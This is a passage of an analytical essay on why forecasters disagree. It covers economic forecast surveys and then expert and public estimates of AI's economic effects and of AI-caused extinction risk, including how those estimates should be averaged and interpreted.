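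Dan Bernhardt, Murillo Campello and Edward Kutsoati tested company analysts' earnings forecasts in *Who Herds?* (2006). If an analyst reports an honest central estimate, the outcome should fall above it about half the time, whether the estimate is above or below the consensus. An analyst who exaggerates differences from the consensus will too often be too high when above it and too low when below it. Analysts who herd will show the opposite pattern. The results showed exaggeration, not herding. But overconfidence would produce the same pattern, so the test cannot establish the motive.

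The SPF and ECB SPF publish individual forecasts without names. Clements and colleagues think this may discourage strategic reporting. If so, incentives should explain less of the spread in these surveys than in Blue Chip, which identifies its forecasters.

Some forecasters may report a number above or below what they expect because errors in one direction are worse for them. Capistrán and Timmermann proposed this explanation for inflation forecasts in 2009. Suppose two economists have the same probability distribution for inflation, but one reports a quarter of a standard deviation above its mean and the other a quarter below. Their forecasts differ by 0.25 percentage points when the standard deviation is 0.5, and by 1 point when it is 2. Disagreement of this kind would rise in proportion to uncertainty, even though the two economists hold the same beliefs about inflation.

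Li and Tay partly controlled for shading by keeping only density forecasts whose mean or median was consistent with the same person's point forecast. This left roughly 30 forecasters a quarter, and their forecasts still differed, so shading of point forecasts can't fully explain the disagreement.

### Overreaction to news

Honest forecasters can also disagree because they use their information badly. Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli, Yueran Ma and Andrei Shleifer, in *Over-reaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (2018), found that individual forecasters tend to overreact to news. Their forecasts tend to be too high after an upward revision and too low after a downward one. If a forecaster used information rationally, their revisions would not predict their own errors.

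In the private-signal model, forecasters who give their own signals too much weight can raise disagreement much more than they raise forecast error. When public information and private signals both have an error variance of 1, each should get a weight of one half. If forecasters instead give their own signals a weight of 0.7, disagreement rises from 0.25 to 0.49, but the expected squared error of each forecast rises only from 0.50 to 0.58. Someone who judged uncertainty by disagreement would think uncertainty had nearly doubled.

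The consensus can underreact to new information even when every individual forecaster overreacts. If public information puts inflation at 2 percent but it is actually heading for 4, the private signals in a large panel average 4. Forecasters who give their own signals a weight of 0.7 then produce a consensus of 3.4. Together, the signals would justify a forecast of almost 4, but each forecaster sees only one of them and so still gives some weight to the public figure. Yet a forecaster whose signal was 6 percent overreacts by predicting 4.8, when the best forecast given that signal would have been 4.

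Researchers disagree about whether forecasters overreact to news. Clements notes that Jeffrey Fuhrer found in 2018 that individuals instead smooth their responses, while Tobias Broer and Alexandre Kohlhas found overreaction and attributed it to overconfidence.

### Contrarian forecasters

Clements tried to measure how much of the disagreement among forecasters comes from inefficient forecasts, whatever the cause of the inefficiency. He took the 50 people who had answered the US SPF most often between late 1990 and mid-2017 and compared each person's forecasts of output, consumption and investment with the outcomes. He counts a forecaster as efficient if no fixed adjustment would have improved their forecasts. For example, if outcomes moved only 0.6 points for every 1-point change in someone's forecast, that person's forecasts swung too widely, and shrinking the swings would have improved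 them.

For forecasts a year ahead, between 64 and 94 percent of forecasters failed this test, depending on the variable and on which release of the official data Clements used. He then corrected each forecast, almost always using only that person's earlier record, so the forecaster could have made the same correction at the time. The table shows the effect on average disagreement.

| Variable | Current quarter | Year ahead |
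|---|---|---|
| Consumption | −20% | +5% |
| Investment | −6% | +44% |
| Output | −18% | −4% |

Inefficiency therefore accounted for a modest part of the spread in current-quarter forecasts, but removing it did not consistently reduce disagreement in year-ahead forecasts. Correcting the investment forecasts made them about 5 percent more accurate but moved them further apart. The corrections are estimated and so add some noise, which may explain part of the increase in disagreement.

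Clements also found that contrarian forecasters tend to stay contrarian. He ranked forecasters by their average distance from the consensus in each half of the period, and the two rankings had a correlation of about 0.55 at both horizons. Correcting for inefficiency lowered the year-ahead correlation to 0.38 but barely changed the correlation at the other horizon. Rich and Tracy found much less persistence from quarter to quarter in the euro area, but a lasting tendency that is small in any one quarter can still show up in averages over a decade.

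These contrarians do not seem to know more than everyone else, since the forecasters furthest from the consensus tended to be the least accurate. Forecasters' rankings by distance from the consensus and by squared error had a correlation of 0.93 for current-quarter forecasts and 0.77 for forecasts a year ahead. Part of this is arithmetic, because distance from the consensus usually adds to a forecaster's own error. Still, persistent distance without better accuracy suggests fixed beliefs or habits more than superior information. Some forecasters may receive poorer signals or care about something other than accuracy.

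### Experiments with public information

Surveys record only people's forecasts, but an experiment can change what people know and measure whether they still disagree. Armantier, Nelson and colleagues (2016) did this with US consumers in *The Price Is Right*. They asked respondents what inflation they expected, told randomly chosen groups either the past year's average rise in food prices or the SPF's median inflation forecast, and asked again. Respondents revised their expectations sensibly, and disagreement fell. Some of the original disagreement must therefore have arisen because respondents didn't know, or didn't have in mind, publicly available information.

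This result fits the wide spread among households. In December 2002, the middle half of Michigan survey respondents gave answers ranging from 0 to 5 percent. The result does not apply directly to professionals, who already know the latest price data and the consensus forecast.

*Subjective Models of the Macroeconomy* (Andre, Pizzinelli and colleagues, 2022) reports on surveys of 6,500 US households and 1,500 experts. Respondents received identical information about an economic shock, such as a rise in interest rates, and predicted its effects on inflation and unemployment. Their answers still varied widely, and some differed even on the direction of the effect, partly because they thought of different mechanisms. A rise in interest rates can lower inflation by reducing demand, but someone thinking mainly of firms' borrowing costs might expect prices to rise.

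### When disagreement is information

Disagreement is informative if it reflects something that would help a reader predict the outcome or judge how predictable it is. For example, it may reflect private knowledge that can be combined by averaging the forecasts. Suppose two large panels both have disagreement of 0.25, and the error in public information has a variance of 1. In one panel, members combine the public information with private signals that are just as precise, and the consensus has an expected squared error of 0.25. In the other, each member starts from the public figure and adds a random mistake. Averaging removes the mistakes and leaves only the public figure, with an expected squared error of 1. Although disagreement is the same in both panels, only the first panel's forecasts contain knowledge that readers could not have got from public data.

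Forecasters can also disagree because they use different models of the economy. If half a panel expects inflation of 2 percent because a price shock will fade, and half expects 6 percent because wages will follow prices, the average of 4 percent is an outcome neither half considers likely. A reader would do better to plan for both possibilities than for the average, and to watch wages for signs of which is more likely.

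A sudden increase in disagreement may signal that economic conditions have changed. Dovern, Fritsche and Slacalek (2009), in *Disagreement Among Forecasters in G7 Countries*, found that the interquartile range of forecasts for output, unemployment and other real variables widens by about 40 percent in recessions. The signal can come late. In 2021, SPF disagreement about inflation peaked only after months of rapid price increases.

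Noise is the part of the spread that would disappear if forecasters kept their beliefs but answered carefully, honestly and with the same understanding of the question. It includes typing errors, rounding, strategic reporting and different readings of the question, such as whether it asks for a mean or a most likely value. Rounding to the nearest half point typically adds a standard deviation of about 0.14 points, which would be a large part of the 0.22 that Clements found for quarterly output growth. Rounding to the nearest tenth adds only about 0.03.

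A forecaster who overreacts has a real signal but gives it too much weight, so overreaction is partly information and partly noise. Noise does not always average out. If most forecasters on a panel shade their forecasts upward, the consensus will be too high however large the panel is.

### A practical test

Someone who runs a survey can separate these causes by removing them one at a time and measuring how much the spread shrinks.

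| Step | Differences that should shrink |
|---|---|
| Ask the same people again a few days later, and average each person's answers | Careless mistakes |
| Specify the exact figure and data release, ask for a mean or median, and discourage rounding | Rounding and different readings of the question |
| Collect answers anonymously and reward accuracy | Strategic reporting |
| Give everyone the same data, and let them share what they know privately | Different information |
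| Ask for forecasts under the same stated assumptions | Different views about outside events |

The remaining disagreement comes mostly from different models and starting beliefs. Suppose two people forecast inflation of 2 and 4 percent. If both are told to assume that oil stays at 80 dollars a barrel and they then forecast 2.5 and 2.7, they were mainly disagreeing about oil. If they still say 2 and 4, they disagree about how inflation works. Repeating the original question would not have revealed the source of the disagreement, because someone who habitually misreads a question can answer it as consistently as someone applying a theory. In the fourth step, panel members should exchange evidence before they see one another's numbers, since otherwise they may move closer merely to conform. Researchers have used structured discussion similarly for forecasts about AI.

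A reader who has only published forecasts can't run these steps, but can compare the consensus with a simple forecast that uses only public data. If outcomes tend to fall on the same side of that benchmark as the consensus, the panel is adding information. If outcomes are equally likely to fall on either side, the consensus's departures from the benchmark are probably noise or a shared mistake. With annual forecasts, this comparison needs decades of outcomes, so for most panels the pattern of disagreement across horizons and individuals will be more practical evidence.

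## The spread of forecasts about AI

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) studied disagreement about AI and the US economy by asking people for forecasts under the same stated assumptions about AI progress. Their study is the AI study most similar to the economic surveys, because participants gave both best guesses and ranges for growth and other economic outcomes.

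### Growth under three scenarios

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The participants were 69 economists, 52 AI experts (staff of AI companies and policy researchers), 38 superforecasters (people who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the US public. The questionnaire took eight hours on average. Karger and colleagues paid experts $100 an hour, but only about 3 percent of those they contacted finished the questionnaire.

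Participants forecast growth, employment and other outcomes for 2030 and 2050. They made one set of forecasts without assuming a particular pace of AI progress, and others assuming that progress by 2030 would be slow, moderate or rapid. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid scenario, it outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks. Participants also estimated the probability of each scenario.

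Economists on average gave rapid progress a 14 percent chance, moderate progress 47 percent and slow progress 39 percent. But they disagreed a lot, with a quarter giving slow progress a chance of 17 percent or less and another quarter giving it 60 percent or more. The table shows their forecasts of average annual growth in the five years to 2030.

| Assumption about AI progress | Median forecast (percent) | Middle half of economists (percent) |
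|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 2.0 to 3.0 |
| Slow | 2.0 | 1.5 to 2.2 |
| Moderate | 2.6 | 2.2 to 3.0 |
| Rapid | 3.3 | 2.9 to 4.5 |

The median forecast of 2.5 percent is higher than eight of the nine official and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared it with, including the SPF's. Economists disagreed more when they assumed rapid AI progress. Individual economists also gave wide ranges. With no assumption about AI, the median economist saw a 10 percent chance of growth below 1.0 percent and the same chance of growth above 4.0 percent.

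### Dividing up the variance

Karger and colleagues tested whether people disagree mainly about how fast AI will progress, as Cunningham had argued in 2025, or about what that progress would do to the economy. They pooled the participants' distributions, as the Philadelphia Fed does with SPF densities, and divided the variance of the pooled distribution into four parts.

They began by fitting a distribution to each person's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, once for the overall forecast and once for the rapid scenario. They had not collected percentiles for the slow and moderate scenarios, so they combined the two and calculated the mean and variance that each person's other answers implied. For example, an economist who expects growth of 2.5 percent overall and 4 percent with rapid progress, and who gives rapid progress a 10 percent chance, must expect about 2.3 percent otherwise.

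The paper illustrates the rest of the method with two invented forecasters. Both have a standard deviation for growth of 0.9 points with rapid progress and 0.6 points without it.

| Forecaster | Chance of rapid progress | Expected growth if rapid (percent) | Expected growth otherwise (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| B | 10% | 6.0 | 2.4 |

A and B give rapid progress an average chance of 25 percent. The pooled forecast for that scenario is 7.6 percent, closer to A's forecast because A thinks the scenario four times as likely as B does. The pooled forecast for the other scenario is 2.24 percent, which is 5.36 percentage points lower. The variance then divides as follows.

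| Part of the variance | Calculation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty within each person's scenario forecasts | 0.25 × 0.9² + 0.75 × 0.6² | 0.47 | 7.8% |
| Disagreement about growth in a given scenario | 0.25 × 0.64 + 0.75 × 0.04 | 0.19 | 3.1% |
| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will occur | average of 0.4 × 0.6 and 0.1 × 0.9, times 5.36² | 4.74 | 78.4% |
| Disagreement about the chance of rapid progress | 0.15² × 5.36² | 0.65 | 10.7% |

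In the second row, 0.64 and 0.04 are the variances of the two forecasters' expected growth around the pooled forecast for each scenario. In the last row, 0.15 is the distance between each forecaster's probability and the average of 0.25.

In the example, most of the variance comes from not knowing which scenario will occur. The variance splits quite differently in the actual forecasts. The next table gives each part's share of the variance for growth, with the last two parts combined as "between scenarios".

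| Group | Year | Uncertainty within each person's scenario forecasts | Disagreement about growth in a given scenario | Between scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2030 | 78.7% | 16.1% | 5.1% |
| Economists | 2050 | 75.3% | 19.4% | 5.3% |
| AI experts | 2030 | 79.7% | 14.3% | 6.0% |
| AI experts | 2050 | 65.1% | 31.1% | 3.7% |
| Superforecasters | 2030 | 83.1% | 10.8% | 6.1% |
| Superforecasters | 2050 | 78.3% | 18.2% | 3.4% |
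| Public | 2030 | 75.5% | 17.5% | 7.0% |
| Public | 2050 | 66.4% | 29.2% | 4.3% |

Disagreement accounts for about a sixth of the variance in economists' forecasts for 2030, so someone who saw only their best guesses would miss most of the uncertainty they reported. Almost all of this disagreement is about growth in a given scenario. Disagreement about the chance of rapid progress contributes 0.3 percent of the variance, and no more than 0.8 percent in any group. Contrary to Cunningham, Karger and colleagues conclude that people disagree mainly about the economic effects of AI.

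That conclusion depends on how much growth economists expect rapid progress to add. The published shares imply that they expected it to add only about 1 percentage point to annual growth by 2030. Two economists who differ by 10 percentage points over the chance of rapid progress would therefore differ by only 0.1 points in their growth forecasts. If they expected rapid progress to add 10 points, the same disagreement about AI would contribute 100 times as much variance. The 0.3 percent is small because economists largely agree that even very capable AI would have modest effects on growth. The decomposition would not reveal whether that shared view is wrong.

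Economists disagree much more about growth in the rapid scenario than in the others. That scenario has about a one-in-seven probability but accounts for about a third of their disagreement about growth within scenarios.

Disagreement can account for more of the variance than individual uncertainty does. For the share of adults in the labor force in 2050, disagreement about the outcome in a given scenario makes up 62 percent of the variance among AI experts, and their own uncertainty within scenarios makes up 34 percent. The figures for economists are 40 and 57 percent.

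### Limits of the decomposition

Two people who assume rapid progress may still picture different technologies if, for example, both imagine excellent software but only one imagines excellent robots. The decomposition counts any resulting difference in their growth forecasts as disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this but think the effect was small, because participants who departed from the scenario descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in software and slower progress in robotics.

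Combining the slow and moderate scenarios has a similar effect, since disagreement about which is more likely also counts as disagreement about economics. But the median growth forecasts for the two differ by only 0.6 points, so a rough calculation suggests that this effect accounts for about 2 of the 16.1 percentage points for economists in 2030.

If someone's overall range is narrow but they give a high chance to a very different rapid scenario, the implied variance for the other scenario can be negative, which is impossible. Karger and colleagues dropped these answers, which made up between 6 and 16 percent of economists' answers, depending on the question, according to the paper's detailed table (the main text gives 11 to 21 percent). They also dropped about 40 percent of the public's growth forecasts for this reason, so the public's shares describe only its more consistent members.

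Two features of the study may also have made the spread look narrower than it was. The researchers capped growth at 10 percent when pooling the forecasts, although some AI experts expected more. The survey also displayed past growth rates prominently, and Karger and colleagues suggest that participants may have kept their forecasts too close to those rates.

### Estimates of AI risk

Estimates of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe vary much more, in proportion, than growth forecasts do. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, many of them specialists in particular risks such as AI, pandemics or nuclear war. According to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, the median expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster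 at 0.38 percent.

The experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters'. Forecasters within the same group may have differed by even more.

The newest large survey of AI researchers comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has run such surveys since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes the results. AI Impacts collected the responses in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. It invited nearly 20,000 people who had published at leading AI venues in 2023. About 10 percent responded, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people invited by mistake.

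For the main risk question, respondents estimated the chance that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 percent, up from 5 percent in the 2023 survey, and the mean was 18.3 percent. The next table combines 1,489 people's answers to three versions of the question.

| Estimated chance | Share of researchers |
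|---|---|
| Below 10% | 49% |
| 10% to just under 25% | 25% |
| 25% or more | 26% |

The mean is almost twice the median because some researchers gave very high probabilities. Neither number alone describes the panel well, since half of its members put the risk below 10 percent and a quarter put it at 25 percent or more.

Who takes part also affects the spread. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in the AI Impacts survey because those companies now publish less at the venues the survey draws on. The nonprofit Palisade Research interviewed some current and former staff of these companies on video in 2026. According to a Czech news report, SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about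 half, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 percent or more. Palisade acknowledges that its sample is not representative. It found people through its own contacts, and mainly people with something to say agreed to speak.

FRI also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which has regularly surveyed computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers since 2025. Portfolio reports that the public expected less progress than the experts did in 71 percent of the panel's forecasts. The experts expected generative AI to assist with 18 percent of US working hours in 2030. The median member of the public expected 10 percent, as did the median economist in the survey by Karger and colleagues. The median expert on the panel still expected much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do.

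These differences concern progress and adoption, not catastrophe, and people can agree on one of these questions while disagreeing on another. In February 2026, FRI's panel gave rapid progress a higher probability than participants in the survey by Karger and colleagues had, but its economic forecasts were similar.

### How far discussion moved the estimates

Forecasters with opposing views in the 2022 tournament converged only minimally, according to the Longterm Wiki, even though they went through four stages of deliberation and the organizers rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

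The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) then ran a smaller, more intensive exercise called an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (FRI, 2024) reports on 22 generalist forecasters and domain experts who disagreed about the danger AI poses over the next century and met in April and May 2023. Neither side changed its position significantly, according to Vox's *Why can't anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024). The participants mainly disagreed about the long-term future of AI and about which side bore the burden of proof. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), published in a peer-reviewed journal, presents the study as an exploration of the limits of adversarial collaboration.

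Many participants in the AI studies had probably heard the main arguments before, unlike the US consumers whose inflation forecasts converged when they saw a published figure. FRI also recruited the 22 participants because they disagreed, so the distance between the two sides does not show how common either view is among experts.

### How wording changed the answers

AI Impacts asks some participants for the year by which human-level AI will have a certain probability of arriving, and others for the probability that it will arrive by a certain year. It also asks about two versions of human-level AI. High-level machine intelligence means AI that, without help, can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Full automation of labor means that, for any occupation, someone could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than people.

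Researchers' forecasts of when AI will be able to do every task and when it will be able to do every occupation are decades apart. The two dates ought to be close, because an occupation consists of tasks, so AI that can do every task should be able to do every occupation.

| Survey | Even chance of AI doing every task | Even chance of automating every occupation | Gap (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 |
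| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The gap has shrunk but is still more than half a century. AI Impacts says the reason is unclear, though differences in definitions and in how it asked the questions may contribute. Readers who saw only one of these dates would get very different ideas of what AI researchers expect, depending on which one they saw.

Wording seems to have mattered less for the average risk estimate. The mean was 18.3 percent for the main version of the question and 18.2 percent for all three versions together, so the other two must have averaged about 18 percent. They could still have differed from each other.

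Differences in scope matter more when comparing surveys. The AI Impacts question includes lasting disempowerment as well as extinction, and people can reasonably differ about how much loss of control counts as disempowerment. The tournament figures are for extinction by 2100. Part of the gap between the tournament experts' 3 percent and the AI researchers' 10 percent may therefore come from the different questions, in addition to any effect of the different respondents and dates.

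Surveys that ask about worries instead of probabilities also give a different impression. Portfolio mentions another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern when answering in their own words. The two results are compatible, because someone can give catastrophe a 10 percent chance and still worry more about something they consider more likely.

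*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. The models' figure of 10% matches the median in the newest survey of researchers, but it should not count as independent support for it, because language models learn from overlapping collections of text, which probably include earlier surveys of this kind.

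### When most of a panel was wrong

By the second half of 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares these answers with the 2022 forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to results that AI systems later achieved.

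| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts did better on all four, but they also thought each result unlikely. They gave the Olympiad result almost four times the probability that the superforecasters did, but this disagreement accounts for only 0.001 of the two groups' average squared error of 0.895, with the outcome counted as 1.

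An unlikely event can happen even if no one made a mistake. The four results are also related, since better models tend to improve on many tests at once, so they are closer to one surprise than to four, although all four were in the same direction.

The forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The two medians differed by only $1, but the closer one was still $3 too low. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air.

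The AI Impacts surveys suggest a similar shared error about the pace of AI. The median date for AI that can do every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey, then 2059, 2047 and 2042 in the next three. Every revision made the date earlier, but if researchers had used their information well, revisions in either direction should have been about equally likely. Three revisions are few, though, and because different people answered each time, some of the change may be due to who took part.

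A more recent panel did better. At the start of 2025, its volunteers forecast AI progress over the coming year. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that their median forecasts were about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue growth and too high on how much the public would care about AI.

These volunteers were unusual, however. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that half of them expected AI that can do every task by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10 percent chance that it would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. They also forecast only one year ahead, whereas the tournament's forecasters predicted about three years ahead. Their success therefore doesn't show that forecasters in general have stopped underestimating AI.

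### Accuracy and risk estimates

FRI compared forecasters' accuracy on the resolved short-run questions with their estimates of various long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so short-run accuracy gives readers little reason to prefer some forecasters' long-run estimates over others'.

Superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields had nearly identical accuracy scores. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of the tournament forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but it didn't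 beat the trend rule either.

Luck would also make any real relation between skill and risk estimates hard to see. If luck accounted for four fifths of the variation in accuracy scores, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.13, which is too small to be statistically significant with 169 people. Most of the resolved questions were also not about AI, and skill at predicting the price of hydrogen may have little to do with skill at judging whether AI could cause human extinction.

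More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, as do the 2030 growth forecasts in the survey by Karger and colleagues. One tournament question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. In 2022, experts gave this a 9 percent chance and superforecasters 1 percent.

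## What the spread of AI risk estimates can tell a reader

Estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 differ by factors of a hundred or more. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) gives the ranges from the 2022 tournament on existential risk. The middle half of the AI experts gave answers between 0.25 and 12 percent, and the middle half of the superforecasters between almost zero and 1 percent. Extinction either happens or it doesn't, so the spread of these estimates can't be read as a measure of uncertainty in the way an economist might read the spread of inflation forecasts.

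### The arithmetic of a yes-or-no event

An inflation forecaster can choose a central estimate and, separately, how wide a distribution to put around it. For a yes-or-no event, a forecaster gives only a probability, p, which also determines the variance. If the event counts as 1 when it happens and 0 when it doesn't, the variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for a forecast of 10 percent, 0.25 for 50 percent, and zero for 0 or 100 percent.

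Wallis's formula for pooled uncertainty still holds. With m for the panel's average probability, it becomes

m(1 − m) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of the probabilities across forecasters

The average of p(1 − p) is m minus the average of p², and the variance across forecasters is the average of p² minus m². Their sum is m − m², the left-hand side.

Two invented panels of ten people have the same average but very different spreads.

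| Panel | Average | Total variance | Average individual uncertainty | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten say 10% | 10% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Nine say 0%, one says 100% | 10% | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |

A reader who trusts all ten people equally would put the chance at 10 percent in both cases and be equally unsure of the outcome. For a given average, the spread does not affect uncertainty about the event. Any increase in disagreement here means an equal fall in average individual uncertainty if the average stays fixed, whereas economists who use disagreement as a proxy for uncertainty assume that it rises when individual forecasters become less sure.

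The spread shows how much the forecasters differ in what they claim to know. Everyone in the second panel claims to know the outcome, and they cannot all be right. That panel's average also depends heavily on its one dissenter. Without that forecaster it would fall from 10 percent to zero, whereas removing any one forecaster from the first panel would not change its average.

The formula also limits how much forecasters can disagree about a probability, whereas inflation forecasts have no such limit. The variance across forecasters cannot exceed m(1 − m), so a panel that averages 1 percent can have a standard deviation of at most 10 percentage points, while one that averages 30 percent can have up to 46. Groups that consider a risk small will therefore tend to look more united when the spread is measured in percentage points, even if some members' estimates are a thousand times higher than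 others'.

Variance is a poor measure of disagreement about small probabilities. At the end of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 adversarial collaboration, the median "concerned" participant put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the median "skeptic" put it at 0.12 percent. In a panel of just these two, disagreement would make up only 11 percent of the total variance, although one estimate is more than 160 times the other. If the skeptic had said one in a million, that share would barely change.

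The average of such different numbers depends heavily on how one calculates it. The ordinary mean of 20 and 0.12 percent is about 10 percent, while the geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 1.5 percent. Freitas Groff (2023) encountered the same problem in *AI Reference Classes* when looking for historical comparisons for AI risk. In one set of comparisons, about how much of the world's resources humans came to control, estimates ranged from less than one in a billion to 50 percent. Their weighted arithmetic mean was 5.99 percent, more than 400 times their weighted geometric mean of 0.0141 percent. These estimates came from different comparisons rather than different people, but a panel's average depends just as much on the method when its members' answers are this far apart.

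### What carries over from economic surveys

None of the economic studies examined forecasts of a catastrophe. Applying their results to AI risk is therefore an inference, and it is stronger for some results than for others.

Errors shared by a whole panel do not appear in its spread. This is the safest conclusion to transfer to AI risk estimates because it follows from arithmetic. If all ten members of a panel give a probability of 10 percent, their disagreement is zero whether or not the event happens, but their average squared error is 0.81 if it happens and 0.01 if it doesn't. Something similar happened in the 2022 tournament, where the experts and the superforecasters both underestimated progress in AI.

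Economic theory also suggests that disagreement leaves out more of the uncertainty at long horizons and in unstable conditions, because common shocks are larger then. Many AI risk questions run to 2100 and concern a technology that is changing quickly. Lahiri and Sheng's equation does not apply directly, since the probability of an event already determines its variance, but their reasoning seems to apply to how far estimates may move. Suppose everyone puts the risk at 5 percent today and will put it at either 1 or 9 percent in 2030, depending on how well safety methods work on more capable systems. The spread is zero at both dates, so it gives no warning of the change.

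Agreement on a low number would therefore not prove safety. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that estimates may converge because forecasters can now start from the published medians of the 2022 tournament. If the next panel's answers are closer together, its members may have anchored on those figures rather than learned anything new.

### What does not carry over

Economists could compare disagreement among forecasters with decades of later forecast errors. Nobody can do this for human extinction, because it has never happened and nobody would be left to score the forecast if it did. There are few past cases even of lesser catastrophes. AI risk therefore has no equivalent of the economic evidence that a large rise in disagreement usually accompanies a large rise in uncertainty.

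That evidence also came from panels that answered the same questions every quarter. AI Impacts has asked researchers identically worded questions in several surveys, but Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reports that most respondents in 2022 were new. The response rate was 21 percent in 2016 and 17 percent in 2022.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel comes closer. In April and May 2026 it repeated a question from the previous summer about how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-point scale of technologies with credit cards at level 7 and electricity at level 8. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that among the 264 participants who answered both times, the average answer rose by 0.2 points for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters. But 15 percent of participants raised their answer by more than a point,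 and 11 percent lowered theirs by more than a point. The panel first asked about deaths from an AI catastrophe in its ninth wave, in May and June 2026, so there is no record yet of how the spread of those estimates changes over time.

Economists also mostly agree on what inflation is, whereas the definition of catastrophe made an enormous difference in the adversarial collaboration. The study defined "existential catastrophe" as extinction, or a collapse that left the world's population or economy tiny for at least a million years. One reader of FRI's summary commented that extinction seemed perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes from AI in general. When FRI asked about a wider set of harms over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population and very low well-being, the median was 40 percent among the concerned and 30 percent among the skeptics, a ratio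 of 4 to 3, compared with more than 160 to 1 for existential catastrophe.

Public estimates are often vaguer still. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains "p(doom)", the popular name for such numbers, as a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe or doomsday scenario. Two people who agree about the chance of every specific outcome could still give different numbers for p(doom), because they may count different outcomes as doom.

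Economists join forecasting panels because forecasting is part of their job, whether or not they expect high inflation. Opinions about AI risk, by contrast, influence who studies it and who answers surveys about it. Narayanan and Kapoor note that people who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and that the forecasting community overlaps with groups worried about existential risk. This selection can widen the spread of estimates, as it did in FRI's collaboration, or narrow it. A reader of *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* pointed out that critics who focus on AI's present harms are unlikely to attend a "summit on existential security", and another agreed that the survey understated how much estimates vary.

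### When the spread contains evidence

Forecasters may disagree because each has a different part of the evidence, and the spread is then a sign of knowledge. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014) model this case in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* and contrast it with the usual assumption that every forecaster is trying to measure the same true probability and makes small random mistakes. Averaging suits random mistakes, but it wastes some of the evidence when forecasters have different parts of it.

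They give an example with two coins, one fair and one with heads on both sides. Someone picks one at random, flips it, and gets heads. A forecaster who sees the flip should put the chance that it is the two-headed coin at 2/3. Suppose two forecasters both say 2/3. If they saw the same flip, the best combined estimate is 2/3. If they saw separate flips of the same coin, it has landed heads twice and the best combined estimate is 4/5. Their forecasts are identical in both cases, so nobody can tell from the forecasts alone whether 2/3 or 4/5 is right.

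Disagreement can be more revealing. If one forecaster sees a coin land heads and the other sees it land tails on a separate flip, the first puts the probability that it is two-headed at 2/3. The second puts it at zero, because a two-headed coin cannot land tails. The average is 1/3, but the correct combined answer is zero, so here the reader should follow the extreme forecaster, who has decisive evidence.

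The full model treats the evidence as a pool of many small pieces, some for the event and some against it. The event happens if the total is favorable, so its chance is 50 percent before anyone sees any evidence. Each forecaster sees part of the pool, and those who see more give more extreme answers. Someone who sees none of it says 50 percent, while someone who sees all of it says 0 or 100 percent and is always right.

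The next table shows the model's results, averaged over many events, for a large panel in which each member sees a random selection of the evidence.

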